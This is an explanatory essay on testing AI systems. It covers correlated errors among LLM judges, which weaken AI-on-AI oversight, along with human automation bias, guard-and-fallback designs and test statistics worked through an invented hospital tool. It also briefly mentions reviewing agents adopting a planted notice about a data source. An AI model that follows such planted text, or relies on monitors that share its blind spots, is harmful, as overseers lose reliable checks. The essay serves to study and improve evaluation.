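Many developers use one language model to check another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

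Part of that overlap may come from the questions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people answering independently would sometimes make the same mistake. But pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors than other pairs. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

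When one model judges another without an answer key, the judge's own errors distort the marks. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they couldn't answer.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). A judge from another company may still show this favouritism if it makes similar mistakes to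 the model it is judging.

The models in those two studies are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer ones as judges that had to choose the better of two responses. They summarised each panel of n judges with an effective number:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between judges' errors]

If the errors are uncorrelated, ten judges count as ten, and if they are perfectly correlated, ten judges count as one. For ten judges made from five small open models with two prompts each, the correlation was 0.21 and the effective number 3.5. These are some of their results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges:

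| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six of these frontier models plus the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three leading models from three companies provided little more independent evidence than one. Voting raised their accuracy by about one percentage point on RewardBench but lowered it from an average of 71% to 68% on a safety benchmark. The mixed panel had the highest effective number, but its vote was less accurate than theirs on RewardBench because its independence didn't make up for its weaker judges. On the safety benchmark, its vote was more accurate than theirs, at 71.3%.

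These correlations show how weak a second opinion can be. If two models each have an 8% error rate and their errors are independent, the second will be wrong on only 8% of the cases the first gets wrong. With a correlation of 0.56, it will be wrong on about 60% of them, so it will catch only about 40% of the first model's mistakes. A developer who had measured the second model's accuracy at 92% might expect it to catch 92% of them.

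The correlation of 0.56 could be too high if the benchmark has wrong labels. Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong. Judges that get those cases right will all appear to make the same error, and for a judge with an 8% error rate this could account for half of its apparent mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among the ten open-model judges. But those judges were wrong so often that a few bad labels would affect their correlation much less than that of the leading models.

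Checks that use different types of program can still fail together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. Some of these errors may have been cases on which the human raters disagreed, but the study couldn't separate that explanation from shared training or an overly literal reading of the rubric.

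So agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it appears. Disagreement is still useful, because if only one answer is correct, at least one model must be wrong. A developer can make the second model a better checker by giving it information the first didn't have, such as the source document or the result of running the code.

### What search and human review add

HalluHard measures the effect of one layer, web search, by testing models with and without it. On average, search removed about half of Claude Opus 4.5's hallucinations and three-tenths of GPT-5.2's. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that retrieval can itself fail by fetching the wrong document.

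These gains are large but well below the 90% in the calculation above. Three independent layers that each removed half of the errors would cut a 5% error rate to about 0.6%, more than a hundred times the 0.005% that three 90% layers would leave.

People can check things that no program can, but they often rely too much on the system they are meant to check, a tendency called automation bias. Participants in the University of Washington's hiring experiment showed little bias when working alone, so they could in principle have corrected the biased recommendations, but they mirrored them instead. The experiment measured choices between job applicants, so it doesn't show what share of errors a trained radiologist or lawyer would catch.

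A skilled reviewer can still provide little protection against a program's errors. Suppose a doctor catches 90% of the errors when she works through the case herself, but in two-thirds of cases she accepts the program's answer without checking. She will catch only 30% of the errors overall. Sending her only the low-confidence cases would give her more time for each, but she would never see the program's confident mistakes.

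A hospital can estimate how often doctors actually catch the program's errors by having two doctors read the same sample of cases, one with the program's answer and one without it. It can also plant known errors in the normal workload, though these may be easier to spot than natural ones. A second reviewer helps less if they can see that the first approved the answer.

### A simple checker around a complicated system

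Nobody can fully analyse a large neural network, and testing alone can't show that one is safe enough for the most dangerous jobs. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the network as little as possible. They would add a guard, which is a simpler program that checks the network's actions, and a fallback that takes over when the guard finds a problem. If engineers can write both as ordinary software and analyse them thoroughly, they can make a strong case that the whole system is safe without having to make the same case for the network.

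A learned program can fly a drone that must stay inside a certain area. A conventional navigation system checks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system steers it back if it reaches the boundary. Neither conventional system needs information about how the learned program works.

A driverless car is much harder to guard, because the guard needs the pedestrians' locations. If it uses the list of objects produced by the car's own vision system, and that system has missed a pedestrian, the guard will miss her too, even if it checks every planned movement perfectly against that list.

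The guard could have its own sensors and treat everything it detects as an obstacle, without trying to tell a cyclist from a bin. This would make it more independent but also cruder, and a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag is unpleasant and possibly dangerous. Simple emergency braking also covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but prevented no sideways collisions at junctions.

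Their compromise is to add a middle layer, like the limitation system in a nuclear plant. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system would detect an unidentified obstacle and brake hard at the last moment. The middle layer, a separate safety system that also uses machine learning but is more cautious, could change lanes well before that. Nobody can guarantee that the middle layer will work, but when it does, the car needs the emergency brake less often. The strong safety claim still depends on the emergency system, so it holds only for the hazards that system covers.

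A fallback also has to be safe. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. This works without a vote to decide which program is right, because a stopped train is usually safe. A driverless car that stops in the middle of a junction may not be. The fallback must also cope when many systems need it at once, which Waymo's remote staff struggled to do during the San Francisco power cut.

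### What makes a layer independent

A layer is more likely to catch an error if it uses information that the original module didn't have. A program that opens a cited paper can check whether it contains a claim, while one that reads only the chatbot's answer has to judge whether the claim sounds right. The reviewing agents that adopted the planted notice about a data source had little to check it against.

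It also helps if the layer uses a different method. The 1986 programmers worked separately, but they all had to solve the same geometry problems, and some made the same mistakes. A railway signal that turns red whenever two programs disagree doesn't have to solve the geometry. Using a different supplier is a weaker precaution, as the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI show.

The operators who check face matches may also have an incentive to approve them, because they work for police forces, some of which had lobbied for more leads. This doesn't prove that any operator approved a doubtful match for that reason. A force that wants an independent check could have someone outside the investigation review a sample of matches, and judge the reviewer by the errors they find rather than the number of suspects they pass on.

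Finally, a person or system has to be able to stop the action. In January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737, and smoke entered the cabin. On earlier models the pilots knew, the cabin air came from the right engine, so they blamed that engine and shut it down. Several instruments pointed to the left engine, and so did passengers and cabin crew, but the pilots held to their diagnosis. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died in the crash near Kegworth. No one who had recognised the mistake could restart the good engine.

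## Building a test plan and deciding what is good enough

An unsafe system is easiest to stop before anyone uses it. To do that, an organisation should decide which test results would rule the system out before it sees any results. Otherwise, people who have already spent money on the system will be tempted to lower the standard to match its score.

A workable test plan has six steps:

1. State what the system is for and its operating limits: which cases, which equipment, and who checks the output.
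2. Name the harm that each kind of error could do, and to whom.
3. Choose one or two measures for each property.
4. Set a floor for each measure, meaning the worst result the organisation will accept.
5. Test each module, then the whole system with the people who will use it.
6. Repeat the tests after every update, and whenever the cases drift.

The measures have to match the claim the organisation wants to make. NIST warns that they often don't, for example when people treat accuracy on maths problems as a measure of mathematical reasoning.

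Setting a separate minimum for each measure prevents a good average from making up for one dangerous result. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes something similar for military AI, with a minimum standard in each of five areas, from data quality to operator training. It doesn't give thresholds that apply to every system. In its example, whether a 5% error rate is tolerable depends on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations.

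### An invented hospital tool

The hospital, the tool and all the results in this example are invented. The tool has two modules. A detector flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, and a language model drafts the report, which a radiologist edits and signs. The hospital will use the tool only for adults, on scans from its fixed X-ray machines and from the portable ones that staff wheel to patients too ill to move.

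A missed collapsed lung can leave a patient untreated, a false alarm wastes a radiologist's time, and an invented sentence in a report can mislead a doctor who never looks at the scan. The hospital's radiologists miss about 10% of collapsed lungs when they work without the tool, so the hospital requires the tool to miss no more than that. The radiologists will accept three false alarms for each real case the tool finds. One scan in 50 shows a collapsed lung, so a tool that finds 90% of them could have a false positive rate of up to 5.5%, which the hospital rounds down to 5%.

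It tests the detector on 4,000 past scans, 400 of which show a collapsed lung. A random sample would have contained only about 80. Adding positive cases gives a better estimate of the miss rate, but it inflates precision, which is 72% in the test and would be about 32% in use. Radiologists also check 500 drafts for statements that neither the scan nor the patient's record supports.

| Property | Measure | Floor | Result | |
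|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Scans classified correctly | at least 95% | 95.6% | pass |
| False positives | Healthy scans flagged | at most 5% | 4.0% | pass |
| Misses | Collapsed lungs not flagged | at most 10% | 8.0% | pass |
| Embedded bias | Miss rate for women or men, whichever is higher | at most 15% | 10.0% (women) | pass |
| Brittleness | Miss rate on the worse type of machine | at most 15% | 22.5% (portable) | fail |
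| Hallucination | Drafts with an unsupported statement | at most 2% | 5.0% | fail |
| Uncertainty | Detector's mistakes that fall among the least confident fifth of scans | at least 60% | 68% | pass |

The detector missed 18 of the 80 collapsed lungs on scans from portable machines and 14 of the 320 on scans from fixed machines. The overall miss rate looks fine because most scans come from fixed machines, but the sickest patients are scanned on portable ones.

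Of the 25 bad drafts, 19 compared the scan with an earlier one that didn't exist. The language model still did this when a radiologist typed in the correct findings, so a better detector would not have solved the problem.

The vendor retrains the detector with more portable scans. The hospital gives the language model a list of each patient's earlier scans and adds a few lines of ordinary code that, when the list is empty, hold back any draft mentioning a comparison. Until the new version passes, the hospital could use the tool only on scans from fixed machines, since narrowing the use is often the quickest fix.

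The hospital then repeats every test on new scans, because a change that improves one property can worsen another. It also collects enough extra portable scans to have 400 that show a collapsed lung. The detector misses 32 of those, or 8%, and 3 of 500 drafts contain an unsupported statement. The false positive rate has risen to 4.7%, which is still acceptable, and the other measures meet their floors. Accuracy has fallen from 95.6% to 95.3%, so a buyer comparing the two versions on accuracy alone would choose the earlier one, which failed.

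Finally, the hospital tests the tool together with its users. Radiologists receive a normal workload that includes 60 drafts with known errors, and they sign nine of those drafts uncorrected. That rate of 15% is below the 20% limit, but with only 60 drafts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 27%, so the true rate could easily be above the limit.

### How much testing a claim needs

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

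(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the hospital can claim a failure rate below about 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take 150 days at 200 scans a day. Even a few failures raise the requirement considerably:

| Failures seen in n trials | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
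|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | about 78,000 |

A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the maximum allowed, it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures gives it a better chance of passing. The hospital should fix the number of trials and permitted failures in advance, because a tester who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will eventually pass some bad systems.

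The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Running the same 3,000 scans ten times doesn't give 30,000 independent trials, because a system that reads a scan correctly once will probably do so again. More runs per question can reduce the margin of error, as NIST found with language models, but they can't make up for a narrow range of questions.

Random trials estimate how often a system fails on the usual mix of cases, but they are a poor way to find its worst behaviour. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why by comparing these systems with aircraft. Engineers can test a plane at selected speeds and estimate what happens in between, because its behaviour mostly changes smoothly and they can use physics to predict exceptions, such as those near the speed of sound. For most learned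 systems, no theory predicts where sudden changes will occur, and bad results can be scattered among good ones.

The guidebook therefore recommends adding searches for failures, in which each result determines what the tester tries next. For the hospital, that might mean rotating or darkening a scan slightly and following whichever change makes the detector least certain. This can find a serious fault that testing on 30,000 ordinary scans would miss. But the tester can't calculate the detector's failure rate from the results, because the search favors scans that are likely to cause failures.

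### Why subgroups need so many cases

Every split of the results leaves fewer cases in each part. Suppose the hospital does complete 30,000 trials without a failure:

| Part of the test | Trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All scans | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One of 12 equal combinations of sex, machine and age band | 2,500 | about 1 in 830 |
| A group that makes up 2% of patients | 600 | 1 in 200 |

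To make the 1-in-10,000 claim for the smallest group alone, the hospital would need 30,000 scans from that group. An ordinary sample would have to contain 1.5 million scans to include that many.

Miss rates are harder still to estimate, because only positive cases count. For a true miss rate of 10%, the approximate margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / number of positive cases)

This gives a margin of about 3 percentage points for all 400 collapsed lungs in the original test, and 4 points for the 200 in women. If 40 were in women imaged on portable machines, the margin for them would be about 9 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many cases.

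The hospital therefore collected extra portable scans for the retest. If it had used another 80 scans and the detector had missed 6, the miss rate would have been 7.5%, with an interval from about 3% to 16%, which still includes the 15% limit. With 32 misses out of 400, the interval is about 5.5% to 11%.

Since nobody can do this for every combination of characteristics, the hospital has to choose in advance the few groups and conditions where harm is most likely and collect extra cases for those. A statistical model that estimates all the groups together can also help. NIST used this approach on the results of 22 language models and got narrower margins of error than from simple averages, but it required more assumptions about the data. For a group with very few cases, the estimate may depend largely on those assumptions.

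### When the test itself is wrong

Some apparent failures are mistakes in the answer key. On τ-bench, for example, faulty airline tasks made agents look overconfident. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns that these mistakes can distort measures such as calibration more than they distort accuracy.

Wrong labels distort scores more as systems improve. Suppose 3.3% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong (Northcutt and colleagues found an average of at least that) and these errors are unrelated to the system's own. A system that is right 99% of the time would score only about 96%, and roughly three in four of its apparent mistakes would be due to wrong labels. The hospital can have two radiologists label each scan independently and a third settle disagreements. It should also recheck any case that every good system gets "wrong".

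Leaked test items cause the opposite error by making a system look better than it is. If a model has memorised a fifth of the questions and would answer 80% of the others correctly, it scores 84%. Evaluators can check for leaks by comparing scores on public and private questions. Artificial Analysis did this for AA-Omniscience and found almost no difference. NIST began a testing programme in August 2026 that keeps its data hidden from developers, according to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026).

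Information about the test data can leak into training even if a hospital publishes nothing. If one scan of a patient is in the training data and another is in the test data, the detector may recognise the patient by their ribs or pacemaker. The hospital should therefore split its data by patient rather than by scan. The Department of Defense considers it good practice for testers to help divide the data.

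Graders make mistakes too. HalluHard's language-model judge agreed with people on 87.9% of its verdicts about content, which is too low to check a floor of 2%.

Let r be the true share of bad drafts, s the share of bad drafts that the grader catches, and f the share of good drafts that it wrongly marks as bad. The measured rate is then

measured rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose s is 80% and f is 5%. When 5% of the drafts are bad, the grader reports 8.75%. After the repair, when only 0.6% are bad, it reports about 5.5%, and the tool appears to fail badly. Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

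r = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

The hospital would have to estimate s and f by having people check a sample of the grader's verdicts, and a small error in f would greatly change the estimated share of bad drafts. If f were really 4% instead of 5%, a reported rate of 5.5% would mean that about 2% of drafts were bad, rather than 0.6%. At rates this low, it is simpler to have radiologists read the 500 drafts.

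### What official documents require

The Department of Defense's guidebook for government test teams covers false positives, precision, recall, brittleness, unwanted bias and the difference between average and worst-case performance. It leaves new issues in testing generative AI to later editions.

The guidebook is critical of the F1 score, a popular average of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

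An alarm with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 0.72, and so does one with 60% precision and 90% recall. Few users would consider them equally good. The department wants testers to ask a system's future users how much each kind of error matters, and to check that developers trained and scored the system accordingly. The acceptable level of each kind of error therefore depends on the mission.

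NIST's recent TEVV-Athlon draft is voluntary and has no standard list of tests to pass. As Marks (2026) describes it in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, an organisation states its objectives, builds the tests, runs them, and then questions what the results mean. The draft also warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people treat it as a target. Marks, a risk consultant, suggests that managers ask what an evaluation didn't test before they rely on it.

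NIST's other draft, on automated benchmarks, covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. It is mainly about what models can do, though many of its practices also apply to robustness. The Princeton University researchers want the final version to treat reliability as a goal in its own right. They object that the draft treats the choice of how many times to repeat a run largely as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and does not cover collecting an agent's confidence in its own work.

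An international network's guidance on automated evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026) doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it can't help the hospital decide whether 8% is good enough.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their instructions for use must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. Under *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Neither passage sets a numerical threshold. The Act covers data quality and human oversight in separate articles.

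These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing-industry body. A hospital would need legal advice on which date and rules apply to a tool that is also a medical device.

| Guidance or law | Force | Properties it names | Who decides what is good enough |
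|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense guidebook | Guidance for military test teams | False positives, precision, recall, brittleness, bias, worst-case performance | Testers and users, for each mission |
| NIST benchmark draft | Voluntary | Mainly capability, with some attention to robustness | The evaluating organisation |
| NIST TEVV-Athlon draft | Voluntary | Whatever the organisation's objectives call for | The organisation |
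| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness, consistency, cybersecurity | The provider, within an "appropriate" level |

Leaving thresholds open makes sense, because a minimum suited to detecting collapsed lungs would be unsuitable for recommending films. But it also lets the company selling a system judge first whether it is good enough. The vendor of the invented hospital tool could truthfully report 95.6% accuracy for the version that missed 22.5% of collapsed lungs on portable machines. A buyer should ask for the miss rate on each type of machine before signing a contract.

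The vendor may not have all the information. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines hiring tools built on another company's language model. The company that builds the final tool is responsible for compliance, but it may be unable to get the technical details it needs from the model's developer. Punzi and colleagues say the Act offers "limited operational guidance". They worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into a list of questions. The hospital tool's vendor could have the same difficulty getting technical details for the report-drafting module.

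### Two proposals for reporting results

A careful test is of little use to buyers who can't find out how it was done. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gathers published results and shows what is missing from them. Its four signals cover whether anyone could reproduce a result, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it can be compared with others.

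The system also records exactly what a score refers to. In one example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" means accuracy on the advanced-maths part of MATH-500, as published by Artificial Analysis.

Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

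The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the scheme calls for. That figure depends on what the researchers chose to require, and an automated system may overlook published details. The missing settings are more serious, because a reader who doesn't know how an evaluator prompted a model can't tell why two scores differ.

Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) propose a more compact approach in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*. They rate a system for a particular task from level 1 to level 4 in five areas: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. A performance rating of level 1 means that the system's performance is unknown. Level 3 requires systematic tests on the actual task and at least one measure of uncertainty, and level 4 also requires evidence of how well people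 do the job with the system. To earn a level, a system must meet all of its criteria.

The ratings describe how thoroughly someone has examined a system, and Steinmetz and colleagues state that a high level for performance doesn't mean good results. The hospital's first version would probably earn level 3 for performance even though it missed more than a fifth of the collapsed lungs on scans from portable machines. The hospital had tested it systematically on real scans and measured how well its confidence predicted its mistakes. A buyer could use the rating to judge how thorough the evidence is, but would still have to compare each result with its floor.
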